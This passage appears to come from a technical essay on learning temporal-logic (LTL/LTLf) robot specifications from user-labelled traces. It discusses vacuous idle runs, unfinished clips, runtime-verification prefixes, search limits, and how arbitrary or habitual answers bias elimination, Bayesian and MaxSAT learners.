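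φ ∧ ¬χ ∧ ¬strengthen(φ, s)

For example, let χ be F(pickup ∧ deliver), which requires a pickup and a delivery at the same step. The idle trace {} separates φ from χ, but the extra condition rules it out because ¬strengthen(φ, deliver) requires a pickup. The shortest remaining trace that separates them is {pickup};{deliver}. A user who wants φ accepts it and one who insists on simultaneous delivery rejects it, without either having to decide whether an idle robot is acceptable.

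Checking a trace that the learner has already found takes little computation, because the learner only has to evaluate one more formula on it. Searching for an interesting witness can take much more. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem from the vacuity literature that deciding whether a system has an interesting witness for an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. In a search like Roy and Huang's, the learner would have to track three progressed formulas at once instead of two, so it could reach its search limit sooner. For formulas as small as the ones in this example, the extra computation hardly matters.

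The more serious limit is that the trace may not exist. For φ and ψ, the expression becomes φ ∧ ¬F deliver ∧ F pickup, and the proof above shows that no trace satisfies it. If an exhaustive search finds no trace, the learner can conclude that every separating trace on this side is idle. It can then ask about the other side, or ask the idle question in clearer words.

For φ and ψ, traces from the other side never have this problem. On {deliver};{pickup}, the rule applies and the robot breaks it. Gurfinkel and Chechik also define vacuous failure, in which part of a violated formula has no effect on the violation. This trace does not fail vacuously, because replacing either proposition in φ with the constant that makes φ easier to satisfy would turn the rejection into an acceptance.

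But the other side can be empty. No trace satisfies φ ∧ ψ while violating φ, so only the idle side can separate that pair. Even when both sides have traces, a trace from one can't replace a trace from the other, because a user who rejects {deliver};{pickup} hasn't said whether the robot may stay idle.

### Excluding rules that an idle robot satisfies

A learner could instead discard the formulas that cause the problem, but discarding φ because an idle robot satisfies it would sometimes mean discarding the target. Ankireddy and colleagues do something similar in hardware verification, where a language model writes security properties for a chip and their tool discards the vacuous ones. This makes sense in hardware verification because a property that the chip satisfies vacuously is unlikely to reveal a bug.

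LtlTalk makes this choice deliberately. Gavran and colleagues consider only one-off tasks that change something in the world, not specifications that a robot could satisfy by doing nothing. They therefore assume that the target is co-safe, which means that any run satisfying it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing the robot does later can undo that. F deliver is co-safe because one delivery satisfies it permanently, but φ is not, because after any finite run the robot could still pick up another parcel and never deliver it.

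Co-safety alone doesn't exclude every formula that an idle robot satisfies. The formula ¬pickup, which forbids a pickup at the first step, is co-safe, and {} satisfies it. LtlTalk's assumption that users demonstrate no more than they need rules out some of these formulas. Suppose the user demonstrates {};{pickup};{deliver}, where the robot spends the first step driving to the parcel. The shorter run {} then counts as a failure, so LtlTalk removes both ¬pickup and φ before it asks the user any questions.

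This works well for one-off tasks and spares the user a confusing question, but it means LtlTalk can't learn a standing rule. Co-safety excludes φ ∧ ψ as well as φ, since a delivery today doesn't prevent the robot from keeping a parcel tomorrow. It also excludes F room2 ∧ G¬collide, because the robot could still crash after reaching the room. The nearest co-safe formula is ¬collide U room2, so a user who wants the robot never to collide would get a rule that forbids collisions only until it reaches room 2. One of LtlTalk's own test tasks, reaching a square while staying dry along the way, has this form.

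## Differences beyond the part of the trace the person sees

A finite run can complete a one-off task, but it can't show that a robot will keep a standing rule forever. A learner that allows standing rules therefore has to query the user about runs that are still going on, and two formulas may differ only after the last step on the screen. This can also happen with one-off tasks, for example when one candidate is F deliver and the other requires a delivery within the first ten steps. The shortest trace that separates them has ten empty steps and then a delivery. If the screen holds only eight steps, the user sees a robot doing nothing and can't yet tell whether it will satisfy either rule.

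The difference can be out of sight for three reasons:

- The separating trace never ends, so any clip shows only its beginning.
- The separating trace is finite, but the display cuts it off.
- The learner stops searching before it reaches a separating trace, so it has nothing to show.

The user still gives an answer when a clip stops too early, and that answer can mislead the learner. If the search stops too early, the user gets no question, so a wrong formula may go undetected.

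### What the beginning of a trace can settle

A finite beginning u of a trace is a good prefix for a formula if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if no continuation does. Any prefix that contains a delivery is good for F deliver, and any prefix that contains a collision is bad for G¬collide. Extending a good or bad prefix doesn't change which it is.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, took these terms from Kupferman and Vardi and built a three-valued verdict on them:

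- [u ⊨ φ] = true if u is a good prefix for φ
- [u ⊨ φ] = false if u is a bad prefix for φ
- [u ⊨ φ] = ? (inconclusive) otherwise

The "?" verdict was designed for monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and report success or failure as soon as it is certain. In one example, a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. The monitor reports "?" until the program starts a thread or finishes initialising. With only two verdicts, it would have to report success or failure while both were still possible.

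A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a co-safety formula if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix.

| Rule | Safety | Co-safety |
|---|---|---|
| G¬collide | yes | no |
| F deliver | no | yes |
| Deliver within ten steps | yes | yes |
| G(pickup → F deliver) | no | no |
| GF dock (the robot keeps returning to its dock) | no | no |

No prefix determines whether either of the last two rules is satisfied. Whatever the robot has done so far, it could still deliver everything and stop, which satisfies G(pickup → F deliver), or pick up one more parcel and keep it, which violates the formula. Every prefix is therefore ugly for these two rules, the term Bauer and colleagues use for a prefix with no good or bad finite extension.

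A yes-or-no label on u can decide between φ and ψ if u is a good prefix for one and a bad prefix for the other. Such a prefix always exists when φ is a co-safety formula, ψ is a safety formula, and some trace satisfies φ but violates ψ. That trace has a good prefix for φ and a bad prefix for ψ, and the longer of the two is both good for φ and bad for ψ. For the two delivery rules, the bad prefix ends at step ten and the good prefix at step eleven, so an eleven-step clip is enough.

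A trace that satisfies the safety formula and violates the co-safety formula may have no clip that settles either one. For example, a robot that stands still forever satisfies G¬collide and violates F room2, but every clip of it is inconclusive for both formulas.

### Eight steps of an idle robot

The eight-step clip is inconclusive for both delivery rules, but the user still has to answer. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* describes three ways to judge an unfinished run. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues wrote it in 2003 for hardware simulation, where a test may end before the circuit has time to respond.

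- In the weak view, a run passes unless something has already gone wrong.
- In the strong view, a run passes only if everything needed to satisfy the formula has already happened.
- In the neutral view, the clip counts as a complete run, as in LTLf.

The strong view suits a test that should continue until the engineer can confirm the correct output, while the weak view suits a monitor that checks for protocol errors with no requirement about how long the test lasts. Eisner and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to switch views without rewriting the formula.

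Someone watching the idle robot could take any of these views:

| View | F deliver | Deliver within ten steps | G¬collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | accept | accept | accept |
| Neutral | reject | reject | accept |
| Strong | reject | reject | reject |

The two delivery columns are identical, so the answer depends only on the user's view and reveals nothing about which delivery rule they want. A learner that has the whole eleven-step trace in memory will wrongly treat "yes" as support for F deliver and "no" as support for the ten-step limit. It will delete the rule the user wants if a user who wants the ten-step limit takes the weak view and accepts the clip, or if a user who wants F deliver takes the neutral view and rejects it.

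The user may instead guess how the run continues. Under either rule, a user who expects a delivery at step nine will accept the clip, and one who thinks the robot has broken down will reject it. The guess could still depend slightly on the rule, since a user with a ten-step limit has more reason to worry at step eight. Suppose users who want F deliver accept the clip 70% of the time and users who want the limit accept it 40% of the time. If both rules are equally likely, the answer gives about 0.07 bit of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer about the full trace.

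Showing eleven steps makes the difference between this pair visible, but a longer limit would require showing more steps. Infinite traces don't solve this either, because no finite set of them can separate F deliver from "deliver within n steps" for every n, as ten Cate and colleagues point out.

### Returning to the dock or staying there

For some pairs of formulas, a longer clip never helps. Let *dock* be true when a security robot is at its dock. GF dock means the robot keeps coming back to the dock. FG dock means it returns at some point and stays there forever. The difference matters a great deal to an owner who wants the building patrolled every night.

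The infinite trace that alternates {dock} and {} satisfies GF dock and violates FG dock. But every finite prefix is inconclusive for both formulas, because the robot could then stay at the dock forever, which would satisfy both, or leave and never return, which would violate both.

On finite traces with at least one step, the two formulas are equivalent:

1. If GF dock holds, F dock holds at the last step. No later step exists, so the robot is at the dock at the last step.
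2. If FG dock holds, the robot is at the dock from some step to the end, which includes the last step.
3. If the robot is at the dock at the last step, both formulas hold. Every step has that last step at or after it, and G dock holds there.

The same thing happens with FG(room1 ∨ room2) and FG room1 ∨ FG room2. If a robot moves between the rooms forever, it satisfies only the first formula, but on a finite trace both formulas mean that the robot ends in one of the two rooms. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) studies when formulas keep their meaning between finite and infinite traces.

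Only the empty trace separates GF dock from FG dock in Roy and Huang's version of LTLf. That trace violates FG dock because a formula that starts with F needs a step at which something holds, and it satisfies GF dock because a formula that starts with G fails only if some step breaks it. Allowing the empty trace is a matter of convention. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) also allows it, and notes that the original definition of LTLf did not.

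This convention affects Roy and Huang's results. Their targets include GF a, FG a and GF a ∧ GF b, each of which has a rival that differs from it only on the empty trace. The exhaustive learner identified each of these targets in all five runs. Because every initial trace had at least one step, it could do so only by querying the empty trace.

Another run had the opposite problem. The target was GF a, and the experimenters gave the learner the false hint F a. GF a implies F a on any trace with at least one step, so the hint was false only for the empty trace. The learner returned FG a, which is not equivalent to the target, but no user who labelled finite runs could have noticed the mistake.

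In simulated environments, Roy and Huang only allow traces with at least one step. A learner comparing GF dock with FG dock would then find no separating trace and drop one of them without asking. This is harmless if every run really ends. But if the security robot runs indefinitely, the learner may return FG dock, which requires the robot to park for good, when its owner wants regular patrols.

### How people read finite and endless traces

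The closest evidence on how people handle the end of a trace comes from *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, who collected over 3,000 responses in five rounds. Two classes at a British university and a group recruited through a research symposium answered questions about how LTLf differs from LTL. A class at an American university answered questions about ordinary LTL twice, first after only reading a textbook and then after a lecture.

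Some questions asked whether a trace satisfies a formula:

| Group | Respondents | Traces | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 22 | finite | 2% |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | finite | 3% |
| Symposium | 24 | finite | 8% |
| American students, before the lecture | 31 | last state repeats forever | 27% |
| American students, after the lecture | 24 | last state repeats forever | 20% |

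The American students were new to the logic, while the others had already studied it, and the groups answered different questions, so these figures don't show that endless traces are harder to judge. The low error rates in the first three rows do suggest that people who know the logic can judge a finite trace well when they know it is complete.

Another set of questions asked whether certain equations hold in LTLf on non-empty traces. One was GF a = FG a, which doesn't hold in ordinary LTL. The error rate for the whole set was 7% in each of the British classes and 21% in the symposium group. The symposium group included leading researchers, though many of them answered in a hurry. The paper gives no separate rate for GF a = FG a.

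Some of the wrong answers suggest that people bring their own assumptions about how a trace ends:

- Four people described red ∧ ¬X blue as requiring a second state in which the blue light is off. On finite traces, a single red state satisfies the formula, so they had assumed that the trace goes on.
- Seven misdescribed a formula that requires another red light two steps after every red light. On a finite trace, this rules out red lights altogether, because the last one could never have a successor.
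- Six wrote FG green when asked for an ordinary LTL formula meaning "green is on in the final state". An infinite trace has no final state, so the correct answer was that LTL can't express this.

These are mistakes about formulas, which a learner never shows to the user. Each trace in the study was also either finite or repeated its last state forever, so the ending was never left open. The study therefore doesn't measure how many people would judge an unfinished clip only by what they see and how many would guess the rest.

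### When the search stops first

A learner can also miss a difference because it stops searching too soon. In Roy and Huang's environments, the search for a separating trace tries sequences of up to 30 actions. If the search reaches that limit without an answer, the learner treats the comparison as undecided. It then skips the rival without deleting it, which is sensible because the rival may be the target.

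Suppose the candidates are F room1 and F(room1 ∨ room7), and room 7 is 35 moves from the robot's starting point. If the search is limited to 30 actions, the robot can't reach room 7, so the formulas agree on every trace the search can find. The user never gets a question about room 7, and the learner may return the wrong formula. This avoids a bad answer, but the user doesn't find out that the choice between the formulas was left open.

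Roy and Huang confirmed with a complete search that the limit didn't change any final formula in their experiments. But their environments were small, with at most 154 states, and even there some of the false hints they generated differed from the target only on traces of 14 to 26 labels. A trace has one label for the starting state and one for each action, so 26 labels take 25 actions, only five below the limit.

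A complete search is possible because there are finitely many combinations of an environment state and two progressed formulas, and a shortest separating trace never visits the same combination twice. If the learner tries every combination it can reach without finding a separating trace, the formulas agree throughout the environment. If the full search takes too long, the learner should tell the user that the two formulas agree for the first 30 actions and that it didn't check further.

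Raising the search limit can turn up differences that are hard to show on screen. A learner that searches up to 60 actions might find a separating trace with 40 steps, which the display would have to show in full or shorten without hiding the difference.

### Completing the trace

A learner should evaluate its formulas on exactly what the user sees. If the screen shows eight empty steps and the message "the run ends here", the trace violates both delivery rules. The learner can check this before asking and use a longer trace instead. It doesn't have to draw every step, since "ten steps without a delivery, then a delivery" fits on one line.

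Marking the end of the trace signals that the user should take the neutral view. This is right for a task with a natural end, such as a taxi ride. For a robot that keeps working, the marker would be false, and the user would judge a different run from the one the rule covers.

The learner could instead specify what happens after the clip ends. Researchers in automated planning often evaluate an LTL formula on a finite plan by assuming that its last state repeats forever. Bauer and Haslum show in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that this convention preserves all the equivalences of ordinary LTL. Roy and Huang do something similar in two of their environments, Taxi and DoorKey, where further actions change nothing once the robot has reached its goal. The display could add "and the robot stays like this forever". Each formula is then either true or false on every clip, but the convention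 can't separate GF dock from FG dock, because a robot that never moves again is from then on either always at the dock or never there.

The learner has to show a loop with at least two different steps to separate these two, such as "at the dock, away from the dock", repeated forever. An owner who wants regular returns accepts this trace, and one who wants the robot to park for good rejects it. Two LTL formulas that differ on infinite traces always differ on some trace made of a finite beginning and a repeating loop, so the learner needs no other kind of trace to separate any such pair.

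The display has to make the repetition obvious. In slides about their study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) number the columns of a trace 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5+", so the last column stands for every later step. A loop of more than one step needs an arrow back to the step where it starts.

Ten Cate and colleagues propose schematic examples, which are patterns that each stand for a family of finite traces. In the robot's terms, one such pattern is "any number of empty steps, then a delivery". If the user accepts every such run, that one answer lets the learner delete "deliver within n steps" for every n. If the user says that some aren't acceptable, the learner still has to find the limit. This is harder for the user than judging one run, because they have to consider runs of every length, including one in which the delivery takes a year.

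### "Too early to say"

If the learner can't complete the trace, it can offer a third answer, "too early to say", which matches the inconclusive verdict. The clip then only has to receive different verdicts under the two formulas, rather than be good for one and bad for the other. For example, after ten empty steps, the ten-step limit has failed but the verdict on F deliver is still inconclusive. A user who wants the limit rejects the clip, and one who wants F deliver says it is too early.

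The third answer can also shorten questions. Roy and Huang's learner needed three steps, {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, to separate G(pickup → F X deliver) from G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). If the user knows that the run continues, {pickup};{pickup} is enough, because the second pickup breaks the stricter rule while the looser rule is still inconclusive.

A learner could misread the answer "acceptable". If a user wants G¬collide and watches a clip without collisions, the strictly correct answer is "too early to say", because the robot could still crash. Many people would probably press "acceptable" and mean only that nothing has gone wrong yet. If the learner then kept only the formulas for which the clip is a good prefix, it would discard the rule the user wants.

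A cautious learner can allow for every view. After "acceptable", it deletes only the formulas for which the clip is a bad prefix, and after "unacceptable", only those for which the clip is a good prefix. This is safe for simple rules like these because a run that passes in the strong view also passes in the neutral view, and one that passes in the neutral view also passes in the weak view, as Eisner and colleagues prove. After the eight-step clip, this learner would delete neither delivery rule, whatever the user said.

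A learner could also split the inconclusive answer into "fine so far" and "not done yet". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart make a similar split for monitors in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, so that a monitor can report that a system will possibly violate the rule or will possibly conform to it. On the idle clip, someone who only wants to avoid collisions would press "fine so far", and someone waiting for a delivery would press "not done yet". These buttons would separate a ban from a task, but they wouldn't separate the two delivery rules, since users with either rule would still be waiting.

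A user who answers "too early to say", unlike one with no opinion, may have a firm rule and just need to see more, so the learner should extend the clip instead of setting the difference aside. It should first check whether more steps could help. It can do this with the monitors that Bauer and colleagues construct, because a monitor enters a special state as soon as the prefix becomes ugly, meaning that no finite extension can settle whether the specification holds. These monitors can be very large in the worst case, although the one for the C++ example has only three states. For GF dock and FG dock, both monitors are in the ugly state before the first step, so the learner should show a loop from the start.

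## How uninformative answers bias the inferred specification

A learner that can't detect an uninformative answer will update its candidate formulas as if the answer were informative. The damage depends on whether the learner deletes formulas or only lowers their weight, and on which other formulas remain.

### One arbitrary label under strict elimination

Take the user who wants deliveries and has no view on the lamp. They have accepted {deliver} and rejected {lamp}, and the learner has three candidates left:

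- F deliver
- G¬lamp, which only bans the lamp
- deliver ∧ ¬lamp, which requires a delivery at the very first step, with the lamp off at that step

Only F deliver is adequate. G¬lamp lets the robot do nothing, and deliver ∧ ¬lamp rejects a robot that needs a time step to reach the door.

| Trace | F deliver | G¬lamp | deliver ∧ ¬lamp | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {deliver} | accept | accept | accept | accept |
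| {lamp} | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| {deliver, lamp} | accept | reject | reject | no opinion |
| {} | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| {};{deliver} | accept | accept | reject | accept |

The learner shows {deliver, lamp}, and the user, who has no useful answer, picks one arbitrarily. If they click "acceptable", only the correct formula, F deliver, survives. If they click "unacceptable", the learner deletes F deliver and has to separate the two wrong formulas that remain. If it does so by showing {}, the user truthfully rejects the trace and the learner returns deliver ∧ ¬lamp. If it shows {};{deliver}, the user truthfully accepts the trace and the learner returns G¬lamp. Once F deliver has been deleted, correct answers to later questions can't restore it.

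The user's click was about the lamp, but it also decided what the robot has to deliver and when, because these candidates differ on both the lamp and the delivery. A larger class of formulas would limit the damage. With a size limit of 4, the learner could also consider F(deliver ∧ ¬lamp), which fits the same click and is adequate. It adds a pointless condition about the lamp but still requires a delivery. With a size limit of 3, the only adequate formulas are F deliver, ¬lamp U deliver and rewritings of these. All of them accept {deliver, lamp}, so a single "no" eliminates them all. A limit of 3 is realistic, since Roy and Huang set theirs one above the size of the target, which gives 3 for F deliver.

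Suppose a class contains only one adequate formula. That formula accepts or rejects every trace, including those about which the person has no opinion. If the person answers questions about such traces by flipping a coin, each answer has a 50% chance of agreeing with the formula, so the formula has a 12.5% chance of remaining a candidate after three questions.

### The same answers under Bayesian updating

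A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a probability and never sets it to zero. Let two candidates, A and B, start at 0.5 each, and let the learner assume that 5% of answers are errors. The user says "yes" to a trace that only A accepts. The learner computes

P(A | yes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

If the user has no opinion, "yes" was equally likely under both candidates and the correct value is still 0.5.

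Repeating the question makes this worse. Each further "yes" that the learner treats as independent multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After three, the odds are 6,859 to 1 and the probability of A is about 0.99985. But someone who says "yes" to everything they don't care about gives all three answers for the same reason, so the correct probability is still 0.5. Varying the trace doesn't help if the new traces test the same difference between A and B.

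A learner also becomes confident when the user answers every question by flipping a coin. If it asks until it has 99% confidence in one candidate, it needs two more answers for that candidate than for the other. With coin flips, this takes four questions on average, and the learner chooses A half the time.

Keeping every formula does let a learner recover from a misleading answer. In the three-candidate example, suppose the user says "no" to {deliver, lamp}, "no" to {} and "yes" to {};{deliver}. Each candidate has disagreed with one answer, so all three have a probability of one third. If the user then truthfully rejects {};{} and accepts {};{};{deliver}, F deliver rises to 90%. A learner that deletes formulas would have stopped with a wrong one after the second answer. The Bayesian learner has to keep asking questions to benefit, though, because after the second answer it gives deliver ∧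 ¬lamp a probability of 90%.

This recovery is possible because F deliver differs from its rivals on traces the user has an opinion about. If the candidates are F deliver and F deliver ∧ G¬lamp, no later question can correct the confidence the learner gained from uninformative answers. Both formulas are adequate, so the robot will still do what the user wants. But a planner that uses the result will treat the lamp ban as almost certain, and may rule out a delivery that needs the light.

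### Which way each failure pushes the rule

Each of the four failures has a typical direction, which follows from the formulas that a learner deletes after each answer.

Suppose a person must choose between two unacceptable traces, and no candidate formula rejects both. Under the condition that Shah and colleagues use, every formula that survives the choice accepts the less bad trace, so the inferred rule is too permissive about that trace. The rule can also be too strict elsewhere. For example, F room1 permits collisions but rejects a collision-free visit to room 2. If a cruder learner recorded the chosen trace as "acceptable", it would delete every formula that rejects that trace, including the target, so the bias would appear even when the target was among the candidates.

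When the user has no opinion, the direction of the bias depends on how they habitually answer. If they have no view on a lamp, a horn and a fan, always answering yes leads to F deliver, and always answering no leads to three bans. Answering by coin flip leads to 1.5 bans on average, and to none one time in eight. This assumes that the class contains adequate formulas with and without each ban. Otherwise the answer can make the learner lose something that matters, as in the three-candidate example.

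A user who checks only whether the robot broke a rule will accept the idle run {}, so the learner deletes every formula that requires activity, such as F deliver. A user who checks only whether the robot did its job will reject {}, so the learner deletes every formula that an idle robot satisfies, including G(pickup → F deliver) and plain bans such as G¬collide. F deliver ∧ G¬collide survives if the size limit allows a formula that large.

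When a clip is unfinished, the direction of the bias depends on which trace the learner evaluates. Take the eight-step idle clip. If the learner evaluates the hidden eleven-step trace, the answer "unacceptable" leaves only the ten-step limit. If the learner treats the clip as a complete run, the answer "acceptable" rules out both delivery rules, because the clip contains no delivery, and leaves rules such as G¬collide.

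| Answer | Formulas deleted | Effect on the rule | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the less bad of two bad traces | Those that accept only the worse trace | Permits the flaw that both traces share | No candidate rejects both traces |
| Shrugs and says yes | Those with the irrelevant ban | Drops an arbitrary clause | The class has adequate formulas of both kinds |
| Shrugs and says no | Those without the irrelevant ban | Adds an arbitrary clause | The same |
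| Accepts an idle run | Those that demand activity | Lets the robot do nothing | The user judged only whether it broke a rule |
| Rejects an idle run | Conditional rules and plain bans | Demands activity in every run | The user judged only whether it did its job |
| Rejects an unfinished clip | Those that allow a later delivery | Adds a deadline | The learner evaluates a longer, hidden trace |
| Accepts an unfinished clip | Those with an obligation still open | Drops the obligation | The learner treats the clip as complete |

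All the "yes" answers in this table loosen the rule, and so does the forced choice. Siu and colleagues found signs that people lean towards yes when they judge traces. If users of these learners do the same, the errors will add up instead of cancelling out, and the robot will typically end up with too few duties. None of the experiments described so far has measured this.

### Why the result looks fine

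The wrong formula in the three-candidate example fits every label the user gave, because a learner that deletes every inconsistent formula can only return a consistent one. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* that a formula with a perfect fit always exists as long as no trace has both labels. One such formula combines many small ones, each describing the first step where an accepted trace differs from a rejected one, with one small formula for every such pair. The combined formula is huge, but a learner with no size limit can use this construction to fit any set of arbitrary answers. With a size limit, arbitrary answers sometimes eliminate every candidate, which at least gives a warning.

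Testing the finished formula on fresh traces is a better check, but it misses rare differences. Roy and Huang ran random tests on the wrong formulas from their early-stopping learner. On unrestricted traces, the tests caught 38 of the 44 wrong formulas within 30 tests and all 44 within 60. In the environments, they caught only 3 of 135 within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The 21 included all 15 from DoorKey, but only 6 of the 105 from the Office world and none of the 15 from Taxi.

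The test runs in the environments took ten random actions on average, which rarely led to a situation where the two formulas disagreed. A formula that is wrong on 0.2% of random runs has an 11% chance of failing at least one of 60 tests and a 45% chance of failing at least one of 300. Catching the error with 95% probability would take about 1,500 tests, far more than a person would sit through.

The simulated teacher in this experiment always told the truth, and the wrong formulas came about because learning stopped too soon. The detection rates should still be a fair guide for a formula that is wrong because of an uninformative answer, since the chance of catching an error depends only on how often it shows up in the test runs.

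With a real user, the test has a further problem because the same person answers its questions. Someone who accepts idle runs because they break no rule will accept them again in the test, so the formula inferred from those answers will pass. The test then measures whether the formula agrees with the user's answers, which may differ from what the user wants.

Coin-flip answers cause the opposite problem. If the user has no opinion on 5% of random runs and flips a coin to label each one, an adequate formula will disagree with 2.5% of the test answers on average. Roy and Huang's test fails at the first disagreement, so this formula has a 78% chance of failing within 60 tests. They note that a learner can add a failed test to its labels and continue, but here that would add another arbitrary label.

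### What wrong hints did to the learner

Nobody seems to have measured how uninformative labels affect a learner of temporal rules. The closest work is Roy and Huang's experiment, which paired wrong hints with correct labels. For example, a wrong hint might be that something required was missing when the target rule was about something else.

The learner used such hints for either pruning or ranking. When pruning, it searched formulas of the suggested kind first and looked further only if none of them fitted the labels. A wrong hint could therefore lead it to settle on a formula that fitted the labels but wasn't the target. Wrong hints reduced its success to 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces, and from 80 to 43 of 80 runs in the environments. When the learner used the same wrong hints only to rank which rival to compare next, it still found the target in every run, and the average number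 of questions changed by at most 3%.

Under strict elimination, an arbitrary label is like a wrong pruning hint because either can remove the target specification while other candidates remain. If an answer may be unreliable, the learner could instead use it like a ranking hint, to influence the order of the questions without removing any candidates.

The number of questions would not have revealed the problem either, because wrong pruning hints made the learner look more efficient. With these hints, the learner asked 13.7 questions on average instead of 16.2 on unrestricted traces, and 8.8 instead of 12.5 in the environments. It also took less than half the time.

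### Allowing for a few wrong labels

The usual remedy for bad labels is to accept a formula that contradicts some of them. Gaglione and colleagues look for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the labelled traces. They use a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy the mandatory constraints and satisfies as many of the optional ones as it can. The mandatory constraints ensure that the solution is a well-formed formula and is evaluated correctly on each trace. Each label is an optional constraint with a weight. The program starts with formulas of size 1 and increases the size until the satisfied labels make up at least 1 − κ of the total weight.

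MaxSAT is close to the Bayesian calculation. With a fixed error rate of 5%, each disagreement with a label makes a formula 19 times less likely, so the most probable candidate is the one with the fewest disagreements. MaxSAT adds a preference for small formulas, but it also in effect treats labeling errors as independent.

Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples, each with 12 to 1,000 traces, from common LTL patterns, then made a second set by flipping up to 5% of the labels at random. They limited each run to 15 minutes.

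| Learner | Timeouts, clean labels | Timeouts, noisy labels | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |

Tolerance helps the learner finish and keeps the formulas short, but a short formula can be wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often the learner recovered the original pattern. When all the labels are correct, any formula smaller than the exact learner's must misclassify at least one trace. Some of the reduction in size may therefore come from dropping parts of the true rule.

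MaxSAT can do little with few answers. In the three-candidate example, with an arbitrary "no" for the lamp trace, the five labels leave three formulas tied for smallest if the solver may ignore one label: F deliver, X deliver and ¬lamp. The solver ignores the arbitrary "no" to keep F deliver, but has to ignore a truthful answer to keep either of the others. The two extra truthful labels from the Bayesian example, on {};{} and {};{};{deliver}, break the tie in favour of F deliver, so MaxSAT does recover from a single arbitrary label once it has enough truthful ones.

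Active learners are designed to collect fewer labels than that. Roy and Huang's learner finished with about 16 labels on average, and one wrong label out of 16 is 6.25%, so κ = 0.05 would not allow even one.

It also fails when the user is consistent. If they say no to every trace with the lamp on, each answer adds an error to F deliver, while F deliver ∧ G¬lamp fits perfectly. The solver can't identify these answers as errors because they agree with one another. Weighting the traces could partly help. Gaglione and colleagues allow each trace its own weight, which they use to build decision trees. A learner could give a low weight to labels on idle runs and unfinished clips, which it can detect without the user's help. It can't do the same when the user has no opinion unless the user says so.

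### Dropping contradictory answers

Shah and colleagues' learner drops contradictory answers. It can detect two kinds of contradiction: circular preferences, and a preference for a trace the user labelled unacceptable over one they labelled acceptable. In their robustness test, the learner dropped more answers and needed more questions as the error rate rose.

In the three-candidate example, the learner reaches a contradiction if it has all three later answers: "no" to {deliver, lamp}, "no" to {} and "yes" to {};{deliver}. No candidate fits all three, but any two fit one candidate, so the contradiction doesn't reveal which answer was uninformative. Dropping one at random restores F deliver a third of the time. Dropping all three, as Shah and colleagues' program does with the answers its solver identifies as conflicting, returns the learner to where it started and loses two truthful answers.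 If the user says "no" to the lamp trace again, the contradiction can recur.

Habitual answers may never contradict anything. A user who says yes to every idle run gives consistent labels, so the learner keeps them all.

### Uncertainty about the trace

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for errors in the trace instead of the label. It groups each observed trace with all traces that differ from it in at most k places, where a place is the truth value of one proposition at one step. The formula only has to give the right verdict on at least one trace in each group. This suits faulty sensors, and it could also suit a user who overlooks a small lamp icon on the screen.

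It doesn't suit a user who saw the lamp and had no view on it. With k = 1, the group around {deliver, lamp} includes {lamp}, which F deliver rejects, so F deliver remains a candidate despite the arbitrary "no". But G¬lamp also remains a candidate after the truthful rejection of {}, because the group around {} includes {lamp} too. And deliver ∧ ¬lamp remains after the acceptance of {};{deliver}, because it accepts the nearby {deliver};{deliver}. After three answers the learner still has all three candidates. Learners tend to show the shortest trace that separates two formulas, and on such short traces a single change often reverses a formula's verdict.

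Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. For a heating and cooling system, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests, their method returned the rule that the room is occupied whenever the air conditioning is on, which reverses the implication. In another six tests, it recovered parts of five rules. None of the ten formulas was equivalent to the true one, but they were generally closer to it than the formulas from Gaglione and colleagues' learner.

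### Reweighting the questions

Machine learning researchers use "bias in active learning" for a different problem. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, start from the fact that a learner which picks its own examples doesn't see a representative sample, so its error on those examples is a biased estimate of its error in general. They correct this with weights. If the learner labels M examples from a pool of N and picks the m-th with probability q, that example's error gets the weight

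v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

With uniform sampling, every weight is 1. Suppose instead that a learner has a pool of 1,000 traces and can ask ten questions. If it gives a particular lamp trace a 50% chance of being drawn first, and then draws it first, the trace's weight is about 0.011, so an error on it will hardly count.

This weighting would reduce the influence of an uninformative answer about the lamp, but only because the learner was very likely to choose that trace. A truthful answer about a rare collision would get the same low weight if the learner was equally likely to choose its trace. The weights correct for how the learner selected traces, but not for unreliable labels. They also require every trace in the pool to have some chance of selection, and a learner that always shows the shortest separating trace doesn't meet that requirement. Farquhar and colleagues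 suggest picking at random some of the time, but for a learner of temporal rules that would try the user's patience with traces that may not separate any specifications.

### Putting the missing opinion into the model

A Bayesian learner can instead include the possibility that the user has no opinion. Suppose it assigns this a probability of 20% for the difference between A and B, and models such a user as repeating one answer out of habit, equally likely to be yes or no. For the other 80%, it keeps the 5% error rate. The first "yes" then raises the probability of A to 0.86 instead of 0.95, and a second raises it to 0.89. Further identical answers slowly lower it, because a user with an opinion would make an occasional error, while a user answering out of habit would not vary.

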